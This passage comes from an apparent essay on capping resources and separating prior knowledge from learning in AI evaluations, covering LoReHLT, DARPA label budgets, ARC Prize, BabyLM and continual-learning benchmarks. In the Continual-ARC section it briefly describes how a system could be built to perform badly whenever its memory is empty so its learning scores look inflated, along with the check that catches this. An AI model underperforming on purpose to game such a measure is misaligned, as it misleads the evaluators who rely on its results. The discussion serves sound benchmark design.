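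NIST took a few rounds to match the first of those times. In 2016, teams submitted results one, two and four weeks after the start, according to an announcement from Audrey Tong of NIST. NIST's *LoReHLT Evaluations* lists three checkpoints each for 2016 and 2017, and two each for 2018 and 2019. The 2018 checkpoints came 24 hours and nine days after the start.

NIST (2018) set three tasks in its evaluation plan. Systems had to translate texts into English. They had to find names of people, places and organisations and match them to database entries. They also had to fill in "situation frames", which record a type of need, such as food, shelter or evacuation, along with its place and urgency. Teams in DARPA's programme had to take part, and other researchers could join for free.

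| Date in 2018 | What teams received or submitted | Time with a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| June 29 | All data, in encrypted form | None |
| July 2, noon | Names of the two languages; keys to the first training pack and the test material | Up to 1 hour before the first checkpoint |
| July 3, noon | First results due; keys to the second training pack | Up to 5 hours in total before the second |
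| July 11, noon | Second results due | None |

The languages were Kinyarwanda, spoken in Rwanda, and Sinhala, spoken in Sri Lanka. Teams had downloaded the encrypted files three days earlier, so NIST only had to send out the decryption keys, and no team lost part of the first day to a slow connection.

The first pack was to include about 225,000 words of text in each language, 300,000 words with English translations, a dictionary of roughly 10,000 entries, some recorded speech and a few aids such as a grammar book. All of it dated from before the disaster. The second pack contained up to 1.5 million untranslated words from during or after the disaster, and up to 50,000 words of English about it.

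The native speaker could not be a professional linguist. NIST counted the hours separately for each language and each task, so a team that entered all three tasks had up to 15 hours per language. Some teams also got more out of an hour than others. In *ELISA System Description for LoReHLT 2018*, Cardenas, Gowda and colleagues mention two Sinhala speakers who worked for two hours each. One translated 728 words and the other 1,324.

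### The rule against "knowing the future"

NIST could test systems only on a past disaster, because it needed existing messages to translate, so anyone could look up how the disaster had ended. To deal with this, NIST set a "time machine principle" that required teams to act as if the disaster were just beginning. Once teams knew which disaster it was, they could not search for material about it in any language or ask the native speaker about it. A team that had already collected reports on every disaster it could find had to be able to remove everything dated after this one began. The second training pack stood in for the news that would have reached relief workers in the meantime.

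The ban on questions made the test less realistic, since a relief agency with a local speaker on the phone would certainly ask about the earthquake. NIST explains that the gradual arrival of news is harder to simulate with a native speaker than with extra training data, and that the ban made the evaluation easier to manage. The clinic's tester would need a similar rule if a neighbouring region had already adopted the new codes, because the supplier could find coded records there that the clinic would not have had in time.

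### Constrained and unconstrained conditions

Every team had to enter the constrained condition, a run with only the permitted resources. For the two test languages, these were the data packs and the capped hours with a native speaker. Teams could also use multilingual systems they had already built. If such a system happened to include some Kinyarwanda or Sinhala, they had to report it but did not have to remove it. Teams could not put the test texts through Google Translate, because translation was one of the tasks.

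In the optional unconstrained condition, teams could also use other public data, material on the two languages that they had collected before the announcement, and more time with a native speaker. They still could not search for news of the disaster, so a team that entered both conditions could see how much the extra language material helped without confusing its effect with that of knowing about the disaster.

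The number of attempts is also a resource that an evaluation can cap. NIST limited each team to ten submissions per checkpoint and gave no scores until the evaluation was over, so teams couldn't tune their systems to the test. But it compared teams by their best submissions, so luck could still raise a score, as it does whenever a team reports the best of several runs. The following year, NIST (2019) raised the limit to 50, which left more room for luck, though it shortened the final deadline from nine days to eight.

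### What teams gained between the checkpoints

Cardenas and colleagues published scores from their internal test at both checkpoints. The score of their main entry, which combined several translation programs, rose from 18.1 to 31.5 for Kinyarwanda and from 4.8 to 12.2 for Sinhala. These scores are apparently on the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human translation.

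The Kinyarwanda gain is doubtful. The team drew new test sets between the checkpoints, and many of its Kinyarwanda texts were duplicates, which it admits inflated the results. On new sentences that native speakers translated for the team, the final system scored 11.9 for Sinhala but only 7.2 for Kinyarwanda. The 7.2 is a rough figure, because the Kinyarwanda set may have had only about 50 sentences. Even so, the 31.5 probably reflects the test's similarity to the training text more than how useful the system would have been to a relief worker. The Sinhala scores are much more consistent with each other.

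Teams also had more time, more data and more hours with a native speaker by the second checkpoint, so the rise can't be credited to any one of them. Cardenas and colleagues' account suggests that time mattered a lot. The first pack contained far more translated text than planned, over four million English words for Kinyarwanda and over six million for Sinhala, but much of it paired sentences with the wrong translations. The team began serious cleaning about 14 hours in, too late for the first deadline. The later systems therefore learned partly from a cleaned version of data the team had held since the first day.

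NIST had foreseen some of this. A DARPA team that could not connect its two sets of results had to run an ablation study, which varies or removes one factor at a time to measure what each contributed. The clinic's tester does the same by loosening one cap and keeping the others fixed. The badly matched sentences also suggest that a data cap should specify the quality of the data as well as the quantity, such as whether the coder has checked the 200 records.

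### Label budgets in Learning with Less Labels

DARPA's *Learning with Less Labels (LwLL)* (2018), a call for research proposals, based its limits on a desired improvement, whereas LORELEI worked back from an emergency to a deadline. DARPA wrote that deep neural networks typically needed a billion or more labelled examples to perform well. Companies could often get labels cheaply from crowds of online workers, but this was often impossible for private or sensitive data, which could cost 100 times as much and take 50 times as long to label. The programme aimed to cut the labels needed for a new model by a factor of a million, and to adapt an existing model to new conditions with a few hundred labels at most.

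DARPA turned this aim into budgets for four tasks over two phases of 18 months. Each entry in the table is the number of labelled examples a system could use to reach the target score.

| Task | Target score | Phase 1, new model | Phase 1, adapted model | Phase 2, new model | Phase 2, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 80% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifying objects in images | 97% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
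| Recognising activities in video | 41% | None set | None set | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machine translation | 47% | None set | None set | 1,000 | 100 |

These were targets rather than results. The target score for each image task stays the same while the budget shrinks, by a factor of 1,000 for a new object-detection model. Bieger and colleagues favour this kind of design.

The rules around the budget are as useful to a tester as the numbers. Systems could use as much unlabelled data as they liked, and could choose which examples to have labelled by sending requests to a program that supplied the answers. DARPA would decide before each evaluation which outside datasets they could use. Systems had to work without human intervention. They could generate new data but could not use labels made by hand, because a team could otherwise have met a budget of 100 labels by writing another 10,000 itself.

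A good result under these rules would show that a system can learn from few labels when it has plenty of unlabeled data. That suits an agency with millions of photographs and few people cleared to look at them. It may also suit the clinic, which probably has thousands of old records that nobody has recoded. The table of caps above has no rule on whether the software may read those records, and it should have one. The test should allow it if the clinic would in practice.

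### A money cap and what lies above it

ARC Prize runs contests on the kind of abstract visual puzzle that Chollet designed to test learning efficiency. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, entries to its Kaggle contest can use up to $50 of computation for 120 tasks, an average of about $0.42 each. Because the cap covers the whole set, an entrant can spend ten cents on an easy puzzle and two dollars on a hard one. Capping every task at $0.42 would make the test stricter with the same total budget.

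The 2025 contest used the second version of the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, and the winning entry scored about 24%. Late that year ARC Prize verified a score of 54% for a commercial system outside the contest. Poetiq built the system on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it cost about $30 a task to run. At that rate 120 tasks would cost $3,600, or 72 times the contest's cap.

Spending 72 times as much may not explain the whole 30-point difference, because the two scores come from different systems built on different models. One hidden test set may also be harder than the other. We would learn more about the effect of money by running the commercial system again at $0.42 a task. This comparison shows only that someone could score much higher on this type of puzzle by spending much more than the contest allows.

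"Uncapped" is also slightly misleading, since the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The contest's $50 cap covers only the cost of answering the puzzles. ARC Prize describes the contest entries as purpose-built, so a team could spend months and a lot of money preparing a program that then runs for under $50. Meeting the cap therefore doesn't show that anyone could create such a system for $50.

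### When one resource replaces another

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues remark that the boundaries between resources are fuzzy. This is a practical problem when setting caps, because a team that runs short of one resource will look for another that does the same job. A cap limits learning only if the team can't make such a substitution.

LoReHLT's plan limited teams' hours with native speakers but set no similar limit for anyone else. *The ARIEL-CMU Systems for LoReHLT18* (Chaudhary, Dalmia and colleagues, 2019) describes a team that used both native speakers and non-speakers to mark names in texts, which it needed to train its system to find names. The non-speakers knew neither of the two languages, but they had dictionaries, word-by-word translations and a version of the text in a familiar alphabet. They handled 10,280 of the 16,349 words and other text units that the team marked, or 63%.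 The number of marked names rose from 1,458 at the first checkpoint to 10,528 at the second.

A year later, with Odia and Ilocano as the test languages, a University of Pennsylvania team got more out of its capped hours with native speakers. Mayhew, Tsygankova and colleagues (2019) explain in *University of Pennsylvania LoReHLT 2019 Submission* that team members with no experience of either language marked the names first, and the native speakers then used their hours to correct the marks. The team believes this made the speakers more efficient. It also got a sixth hour for names in Ilocano by using a session meant for situation frames. Its systems had the top scores for finding names in both languages, though its models and training data also contributed.

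Work done before the start can replace data too. Before the 2018 evaluation, Chaudhary and colleagues had gathered 1.7 billion sentence pairs linking English with more than a thousand other languages. These happened to include about 401,000 pairs for Kinyarwanda and 437,000 for Sinhala. The training sets they later cleaned held 327,000 and 434,000 pairs. The rules allowed this, but it meant that the teams had far more to learn from than the data packs and a few hours of conversation.

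Whether such substitution spoils a result depends on what claim the result is used to support. A relief agency could hire English speakers to mark names and keep a large multilingual collection ready, so LoReHLT's scores may be fair estimates of what a well-prepared agency could achieve. But they are poor evidence of how much a system can learn from five hours with a native speaker. To measure that, NIST would have had to cap or ban the non-speakers' work, as DARPA did with handmade labels in its other programme.

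The clinic's caps have the same weakness. If freelance coders charge $1 a record, the supplier could spend the whole $500 on labels and train on 700 records instead of 200. The tester can prevent this by counting bought labels toward the 200-record cap. But if the clinic would consider hiring freelancers, it's better to allow the purchase and report how many records the supplier bought. A cap on processor time has a similar gap if the team can use a commercial model that runs elsewhere. PostTrainBench, in which AI agents train other models, has this gap because it doesn't cap charges for the agent's own model.

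To find these gaps, a tester can ask what a well-funded team would do on reaching each cap. A team short of labels might hire people, generate examples with another model, or prepare more before the start, and a team short of time might rent more processors. The tester must then cap the substitute, ban it, or allow it and record how much each team used. Recording is the weakest option, but it's far better than finding out afterwards that one team had 30 helpers.

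### Falling prices and faster chips

A money cap becomes looser when prices fall. If a commercial model charges $5 for a million tokens, the clinic's $500 buys 100 million tokens. If the price halves, it buys 200 million, and the same software may score higher. ARC Prize's leaderboard marks some of its costs as provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices, and such estimates depend on the price list as well as on the system.

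This is no problem for the clinic, which will pay whatever the price is in the week of the changeover. Its cap should stay at $500, and the tester should rerun an old test if prices have moved a lot. A researcher who wants to know whether this year's software learns better than last year's needs to hold the amount of computation constant instead. Reporting the tokens, the processor-hours and the date of the prices alongside the dollar figure helps both the clinic and the researcher. Tokens are only a rough measure of computation across different models, since a large model does more computation per token.

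The tester should also calculate every team's costs at public prices. Otherwise a supplier that owns its processors, or has free credits from a cloud company, could report a cost near zero for work that would use up another team's $500 budget.

Faster chips loosen a time cap, just as lower prices loosen a money cap. The first LoReHLT checkpoint partly limited computation, because teams used their own machines and some training runs would not fit into 24 hours. Chaudhary and colleagues entered some kinds of translation system for only one of the two languages because of the time limit. Cardenas and colleagues cut the training data for one system because they feared missing the deadline. Processors twice as fast would have eased both problems without any improvement in the learning method. But they would not have sped up the native speakers' work, so faster chips loosen a time cap only for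 the work that machines do.

NIST tried to separate better methods from better resources by having DARPA's teams repeat an old test. In May 2018 the teams returned to the 2016 test texts in Uyghur, a language of western China. They had the 2016 training data, 24 hours, and up to one more hour with a native speaker for each task, and could not collect new Uyghur material. Repeating a test this way is good for comparing results from different years, but the rules fixed only the data and the hours, so two years of faster hardware could have contributed to any improvement. NIST also allowed unlimited submissions and returned a score for each, which let teams use the test itself to choose between versions. A cleaner repeat would specify the processor or cap the total computation, and withhold the scores until the end.

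## Separating learning from what the system already knew

A modern AI model gets most of its practice before the test begins, so a tester can fix the processor, the prices, the records and the hours and still not control how much practice the system has had. For example, if someone gives a large language model two English sentences with their French translations, it can translate a third because its developers had already trained it on a huge amount of French text. The two examples only indicate which task to do.

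The clinic's cap of 200 records also doesn't limit what the software already knew. Suppose the health authority borrowed its new codes from another country, where they have been on the web for years. The software might score 76% before it sees any of the clinic's records and 78% after it has seen all 200. The supplier would have kept to every cap, but the records would account for only two of the 78 percentage points.

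Testers have four main controls for prior knowledge, which they can combine.

| Control | What the tester does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Caps all the text a model ever learns from | Excludes existing commercial models and produces weak ones |
| New tasks | Invents tasks that no system can have practised | Expert time, again and again, because tasks stop being new |
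| Withheld test | Hides the test cases from the system and its developers | Outsiders can't check the test, and practice on similar cases still helps |
| Reset control | Repeats the run with the system's memory wiped before each task | Roughly twice as many runs, and prior knowledge stays unequal |

### Training from scratch on a fixed corpus

The most thorough control is to cap all the text a model is trained on, as BabyLM, an annual contest for small language models, has done since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the current rules. Entrants in the Strict track train a model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a person might encounter while growing up. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million. A new track lets entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese.

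A second limit covers repetition. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a thousand-word article ten times, which uses a thousand words of the corpus limit but ten thousand of the exposure limit. The exposure limits are 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, so most entrants can go through their text ten times. The organisers added these limits in 2025 because entries that used more computation had tended to score higher the year before, which favoured well-equipped groups. They still don't cap computation itself, partly because words are easier to count, and they concede that rich groups can afford more tuning.

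Training models on the same text lets researchers rule out the amount of training text as the explanation for a difference in scores. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares models that learn how to split words into pieces with models that use a fixed split, all trained on the same text. For one type of network, DeBERTa, learning the split raised the average over six tests from 49.4 to 53.7, where guessing would score 42.9. For another, GPT-2, the average rose only from 50.6 to 50.8.

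Progress under these limits is slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Strict winner on language-processing tasks in the 2025 contest scored 58.4, below the best baseline's 63.0. The organisers built that baseline from the previous year's winning design. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. Some of the small models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but scored well below it on language understanding.

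The 2026 leaderboard looks similar, though its scores are on a different scale. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports two Strict-Small entries that ranked 53rd and 60th out of 127. They scored 38.2 and 37.9 overall, against 37.4 for a plain GPT-2 baseline, so beating the baseline by half a point was enough to place in the top half. One of the two ranked eighth on grammar, with 72.3 against the baseline's 65.2. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model a tenth of GPT-2's size that also beat the baseline on grammar, with 71.2, but scored below it overall. Grammar seems to be much easier to learn from 10 million words than most of what the other tests measure.

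The main drawback of this control is that the models are too weak for many questions. To save computation, Charpentier and colleagues looked into prompting the models directly instead of training them further on each test task. They concluded that models trained on so little text don't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. They cite research in which the necessary mechanisms appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The clinic would probably rely on this ability, so BabyLM can't help it choose a product.

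The corpus limit also has a gap. Entrants may use a second model as a teacher, to write training text or grade the first model's output. The word limit counts the text the teacher writes but not the text it was trained on. In 2025 the approved teachers included a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which entrants could train further without restriction. A hundred million words from such a teacher might well be more useful for training than the same amount of film subtitles. Entrants who train on the teacher's full probabilities for each word, the most direct way to exploit the gap, must count the teacher's training text too. The gap hasn't mattered much so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in 2025's teacher-assisted track outperformed those in the Strict track.

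### Tasks designed to be new

Testers cannot retrain a commercial model from scratch, but they can give it tasks it has never encountered. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this with six series of tasks in areas such as sales forecasting, poker and radio monitoring. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on the tasks.

In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. General skill with databases helps, but the agent can't work out the rule about cents from that skill alone. An agent that remembers the rule from question 3 can save queries on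 question 10. Halfway through, the tester renames tables and reformats columns, so the agent also has to discard what it learned that is no longer true.

Such tasks take work to build. Two or three experts reviewed each series for realism and for whether experience would help, and each expert spent an average of 2.14 hours per round of review.

A cheaper method is to choose existing tasks on which every model starts out equally badly. ByteDance's research group Seed did this in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks in science, software and other fields. It picked 18 on which the models' first attempts all scored about 7 out of 100, then measured how much each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. But two models with the same first score may differ greatly in how much they know of the background needed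 to make sense of the feedback. Part of the eightfold difference could come from the newer model knowing more.

### How novelty wears off

A task stops being new once developers train on tasks like it. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that past practice would be of little use. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few pairs of coloured grids. The design worked well for about five years, but the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the first two versions are now part of the training of leading models, whether by accident or on purpose.

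In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, so the model must have learned that code before the test.

This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the private test puzzles, because public puzzles with the same colours had been online since 2019. It also doesn't show how many points the familiarity added to its score.

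The foundation's explanation of how such familiarity could raise a score is more worrying, because the process it describes works even if the test never leaks. A developer has a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this millions of times. Any private puzzle of that type will then resemble one the model has practised. Withholding a test keeps a system from memorising the answers but not from practising on similar puzzles. The clinic's 400 hidden records have the same weakness if the supplier owns a million records coded under the other country's scheme.

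The foundation's remedy is to make private tasks differ in kind from any public examples. That helps, but honest entrants also know less about what to prepare for. BabyLM took a milder approach in 2025, when its organisers published three of the tests only two weeks before the deadline, so entrants had little time to fit their models to them.

### Subtracting prior knowledge with a reset control

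A reset control accepts that a system already knows things and tries to subtract them. The tester runs the same system on the same tasks twice, once with its memory kept and once with it wiped before each task. For each task t, Asawa and colleagues define the gain as

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{wiped}}$$

where r is the reward. Anything that makes a task easy for this system, including having met it in training, raises both rewards. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

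$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{kept}} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{wiped}}}$$

If a system averages 0.40 with its memory wiped and 0.55 with it kept, out of a maximum of 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%, which is about what the best system achieved in June 2026. The table gives results for seven of the twelve systems. Its reward column compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory, while its gain column compares each system with its own score with memory wiped.

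| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
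| Full history in the prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is mostly right, and ACE's result is striking given its price, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did with the same model at the same cost. Agents also tended to stick to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. Gains were large in sales forecasting but close to zero in poker.

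### Continual-ARC: charging for every hint

A gain in the database task may come from the agent memorising facts about this database, getting better at exploring databases in general, or both. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) separates these two kinds of learning.

The test uses the rules behind ARC-AGI-1 puzzles because software can generate endless new puzzles from each rule. The system sees an input grid and has to produce the output. It can request a demonstration, which is another solved example of the same rule, or submit an answer and find out only whether it is right. Each demonstration or wrong answer adds one penalty point, with at most eight of each, so the maximum penalty is 16. A system that never finds the answer gets all 16 points, however few demonstrations it requested, so it can't reduce its penalty by failing instead of asking for help.

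Suppose a system solves one puzzle after three demonstrations and one wrong answer. Its charge is 4, or 25% of the budget. If it fails the next puzzle, it uses 100%. Its average budget use, U, is then 62.5%, and it has solved 50% of the puzzles.

Each system meets 200 puzzles in a fixed order, eight from each of 25 rules. A rule may disappear for a while, in one case for 141 puzzles, and then return with a new grid, so a stored answer is useless but a stored rule is valuable. Lenton and colleagues then compare three averages: U for the system with its memory, U₀ for the reset control, and U* for an imaginary system with perfect memory. The imaginary one pays what the reset control pays the first time it meets a rule and nothing after that. The share learned is

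$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}$$

If the reset control used 40% of its budget on every puzzle, a system with perfect memory would use 40% on one puzzle in eight and nothing on the rest, for an average of 5%. A system that averaged 19% would have L = (40 − 19)/(40 − 5) = 0.6. L is 0 for a system that keeps nothing useful and negative for one whose memory makes it worse.

The reset control faces the same puzzles as the system being tested, which avoids a problem with comparing a system's budget use on earlier and later puzzles. Models with no memory used between 3 and 16 percentage points more of the budget on returning rules than on rules they were seeing for the first time. That comparison would make them seem to be forgetting, although they had stored nothing.

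After the 200 puzzles, the testers freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One uses new puzzles from the 25 familiar rules and measures memorisation. The other uses rules it has not met in the stream and measures generalisation. On each test, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

S should be read together with the raw spending. A drop from 2% of the budget to 1% gives S = 0.5, while a drop from 100% to 90% gives 0.1, even though the second drop saves ten times as much.

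### Notes, caches and trained weights

Most of the experiments used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in a harness called prime-agent that lets a model write notes for later. For comparison, a simple cache stored every demonstration the model had bought and replayed it for free when the same rule appeared again.

| What Qwen3.5-9B kept | S on familiar rules | S on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes in the harness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
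| A cache of demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| A library with one checked program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The notes saved nothing measurable, while the cache, which involves no understanding of the rules, saved more than a third of the cost. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved about 0.25 with its notes and 0.44 with its cache. Lenton and colleagues found that its notes saved less because the harness displayed only six stored entries at a time and chose them before the puzzle was known. GLM had written down a rule for every type of puzzle, but the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns.

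Notes beat the cache only when the researchers told the models what to store. GLM's saving rose to 0.74 after they told it to write a program for each rule, check the program against the demonstrations and reuse it. With the same advice, GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three harnesses. The models could evidently write and reuse such programs, but people who already understood the benchmark had decided what was worth keeping. Even these notes and programs brought no measurable saving on unseen rules.

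Between puzzles, the researchers trained Qwen's weights to imitate what GLM would have done in the same position. Qwen then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with unseen rules, compared with 13 to 26 before training.

Part of that improvement came from Qwen learning to use the harness rather than to solve puzzles. In one comparison, untrained Qwen solved 18 of the unseen puzzles in the harness but 31 in a plain loop without tools, so the harness was holding it back. The trained model still comfortably beat 31. GLM, the teacher, had expert advice that Qwen never saw and may have been trained on many ARC puzzles. The reset control, which is Qwen with its memory wiped, lacks both what Qwen learned in the stream and GLM's knowledge, so whatever GLM passed on counts as learning. The researchers' attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed. The result therefore shows that weights can hold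 general lessons that notes did not, but it doesn't show that a model can find those lessons alone.

The low score in the harness also suggests that a developer could cheat by building a system that plays badly whenever its memory is empty, which would raise L and S. To catch this, Lenton and colleagues also run the model without its harness when they verify an entry, and flag the result if the reset control does worse than the bare model.

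Verification also uses 50 private rules, because the public ones are easy to exploit. The benchmark disguises each rule's identifier, but a program without AI could buy one demonstration, try every published solution on it, and reuse the one that fits whenever the rule reappears. The drawback of secrecy, again, is that AI agents wrote the private rules, software selected them, and no person has tried to solve them.

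### Restarts and second attempts

Long tasks need a slightly different reset control. An agent that works for 12 hours has many chances to find a good solution, so its best score will rise even if it learns nothing, just as reporting the best of several runs raises a score. *EdgeBench* tests for this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. It compares one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs, each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts scored 36.1.

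Luck and extra time can't easily explain the 6.9-point difference, since both conditions had the same hours and the restarts benefited from selection. But the continuous run kept its files as well as its experience. An agent that has half-written a program at hour two can finish it at hour four without having learned anything. To separate learning from saved work, a tester could let the agent keep its notes but make it start the work again.

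*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, has no reset control in its main results, which makes them harder to interpret. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five linked assignments. In one task, an engineer's assistant starts by listing the changes between two versions of a chip design and ends by writing notices to customers about the design's faults. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. To pass, it must meet every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. Assignments it never reaches count as failures.

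The study tested 17 combinations of model and harness twice. The first run allowed one submission per level. The second gave feedback after a failure and allowed one more try. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

That improvement doesn't measure what agents retain, because the second run offered a hint and another attempt, and either would raise the pass rate of an agent that forgot everything once it moved on. Passing one more early level also opens up later ones. The paper acknowledges that isolating retained knowledge would take a matched comparison in which the harness returns to its initial state before each task. For now, the exam is a useful measure of how well agents do long professional work with and without a second chance.

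Even with a perfect reset control, prior knowledge can affect how much a system learns from new data. Suppose two programs both score 20% on the clinic's records with their memories wiped, but only one was trained on every medical textbook. After 200 records, that program scores 80% and the other 50%. The gains of 60 and 30 points do come from the records, but the first program may have gained more only because it already knew what the words in them meant. The test shows that it learned more, but not that it has a better learning method. To show that, the two programs would need the same training data, as in BabyLM.

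### When prior knowledge is what the user pays for

Much of what a customer buys in a commercial model is what it already knows. A purchasing test therefore doesn't need to control for prior knowledge, as long as the real work resembles the test and the model will bring the same knowledge to both. The same reasoning applies to system B's possible head start on the letters.

The clinic's manager should still run the software once with no records. If it scores 76% without records and 78% with all 200, the coder's 20 hours of work raised its score by two points, and the clinic might prefer to use those hours for something else.

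The objection fails if the test cases were in the training data, because the clinic's future records won't be. It also fails if the work will change. If the authority replaced the borrowed codes with its own next year, the software would lose most of its head start, and the clinic would depend on how much the software can learn from 200 records. Any organisation faces the same difficulty with its private files and internal tools, since no model has trained on them.

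The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current models reason well only in fields they have plenty of knowledge about, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. The contrast seems overstated, since a doctor also reasons better about medicine than about shipping law. But if the claim about models is even partly true, a high score in a familiar field is weak evidence of how well a model will reason in an unfamiliar one.

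A buyer and a researcher can therefore read the same results differently. In Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained slightly more from experience than Gemini 3 Flash with its full history, 18.2% against 16.4%. But Gemini earned a higher reward, 8.0% against 3.5%, and cost about a quarter as much to run. The margins of error overlap for both gain and reward, but a buyer with work like this should probably choose Gemini, though the notepad's gain may interest a researcher who studies memory.

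## Deciding how much help developers may give their system

The notepad and the full history are both parts of a harness, and the choice between them can matter more than the choice of model. In Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned about six times as much reward with its full history as with the notepad, at about the same cost. If one supplier picks its own harness and another has to use the tester's, the tester may learn little about their models from a difference in their scores.

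Developers can also help in person during a test, for example by rewording a prompt, restarting a stuck run or choosing which of two answers to submit. The tester needs a rule that covers both the software and the people. The table lists four possible rules from strictest to loosest and applies each to the clinic that wants its records coded.

| Rule | What developers may supply | Question it answers | In the clinic's test |
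|---|---|---|---|
| One minimal harness for all | The model only | How do models compare when each gets the same simple software? | Every model reads the records through the tester's own short program |
| The provider's harness | The model and the software that ordinary customers get with it | How well will the product work for a customer? | The supplier installs its standard package |
| A harness written for the test | Software built for this kind of task | What can this team get out of this model? | The supplier writes prompts and checks for diagnosis codes |
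| No rule | Anything, including engineers on the spot | How high a score can anyone reach? | The supplier's engineers adjust the software whenever it struggles |

A looser rule isn't necessarily worse. If the supplier will write special prompts for every clinic that buys the software, the test should include those prompts.

### The rule for contractors in military tests

US law contains a useful principle for choosing between these rules. Section 4171 of Title 10 bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major system that their company is supplying. The exception is work that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to do when the forces use the system in combat, such as operating, maintaining or supporting it. For example, the company's mechanics may service a radar during the test if they will also service it in the field, but otherwise the soldiers who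 will do that job have to do it in the test.

A manufacturer's best engineers could keep an unreliable radar running for two weeks by spotting faults early. The test would then measure the radar and its engineers together, but the forces are getting only the radar. The engineers also have an interest in the result.

At the clinic, too, an engineer who notices that the software confuses two diagnosis codes can raise the score by adding a sentence to the prompt. But if the engineer leaves before the new scheme starts, nobody will be there to fix the next confusion. The tester should therefore allow the help that the clinic will have. If the contract includes telephone support with answers within a day, the test can include the same support with the same delay.

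This principle limits what contractors do during the test, but not how much they work on the product beforehand. Testers evaluate a radar with all the parts that the forces will receive, and don't remove its signal processor to make the comparison with a rival fairer. So for a claim about a product, the principle supports testing with the provider's harness. It is less helpful to a researcher who wants to compare models, and a 2026 dispute over the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the answer about a product can differ from the answer about a model.

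### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles of ARC Prize's first two benchmarks with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and may be able to press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try the controls, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it.

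The designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need little beyond a basic grasp of objects, shapes and movement. Each game's later levels combine ideas from the earlier ones. There are 135 games, including 25 public ones that anyone can play. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which requires sending the games to the providers' servers, and keeps the other 55 for its contest.

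The score depends on how many actions the system needs when it meets a game for the first time. If a system completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

In ARC Prize's example, people need 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. If the ratio of human actions to system actions were not squared, a system that took 20 actions would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous. To save money, they stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing the level after that would earn at most 4%, so stopping the system has little effect on its score.

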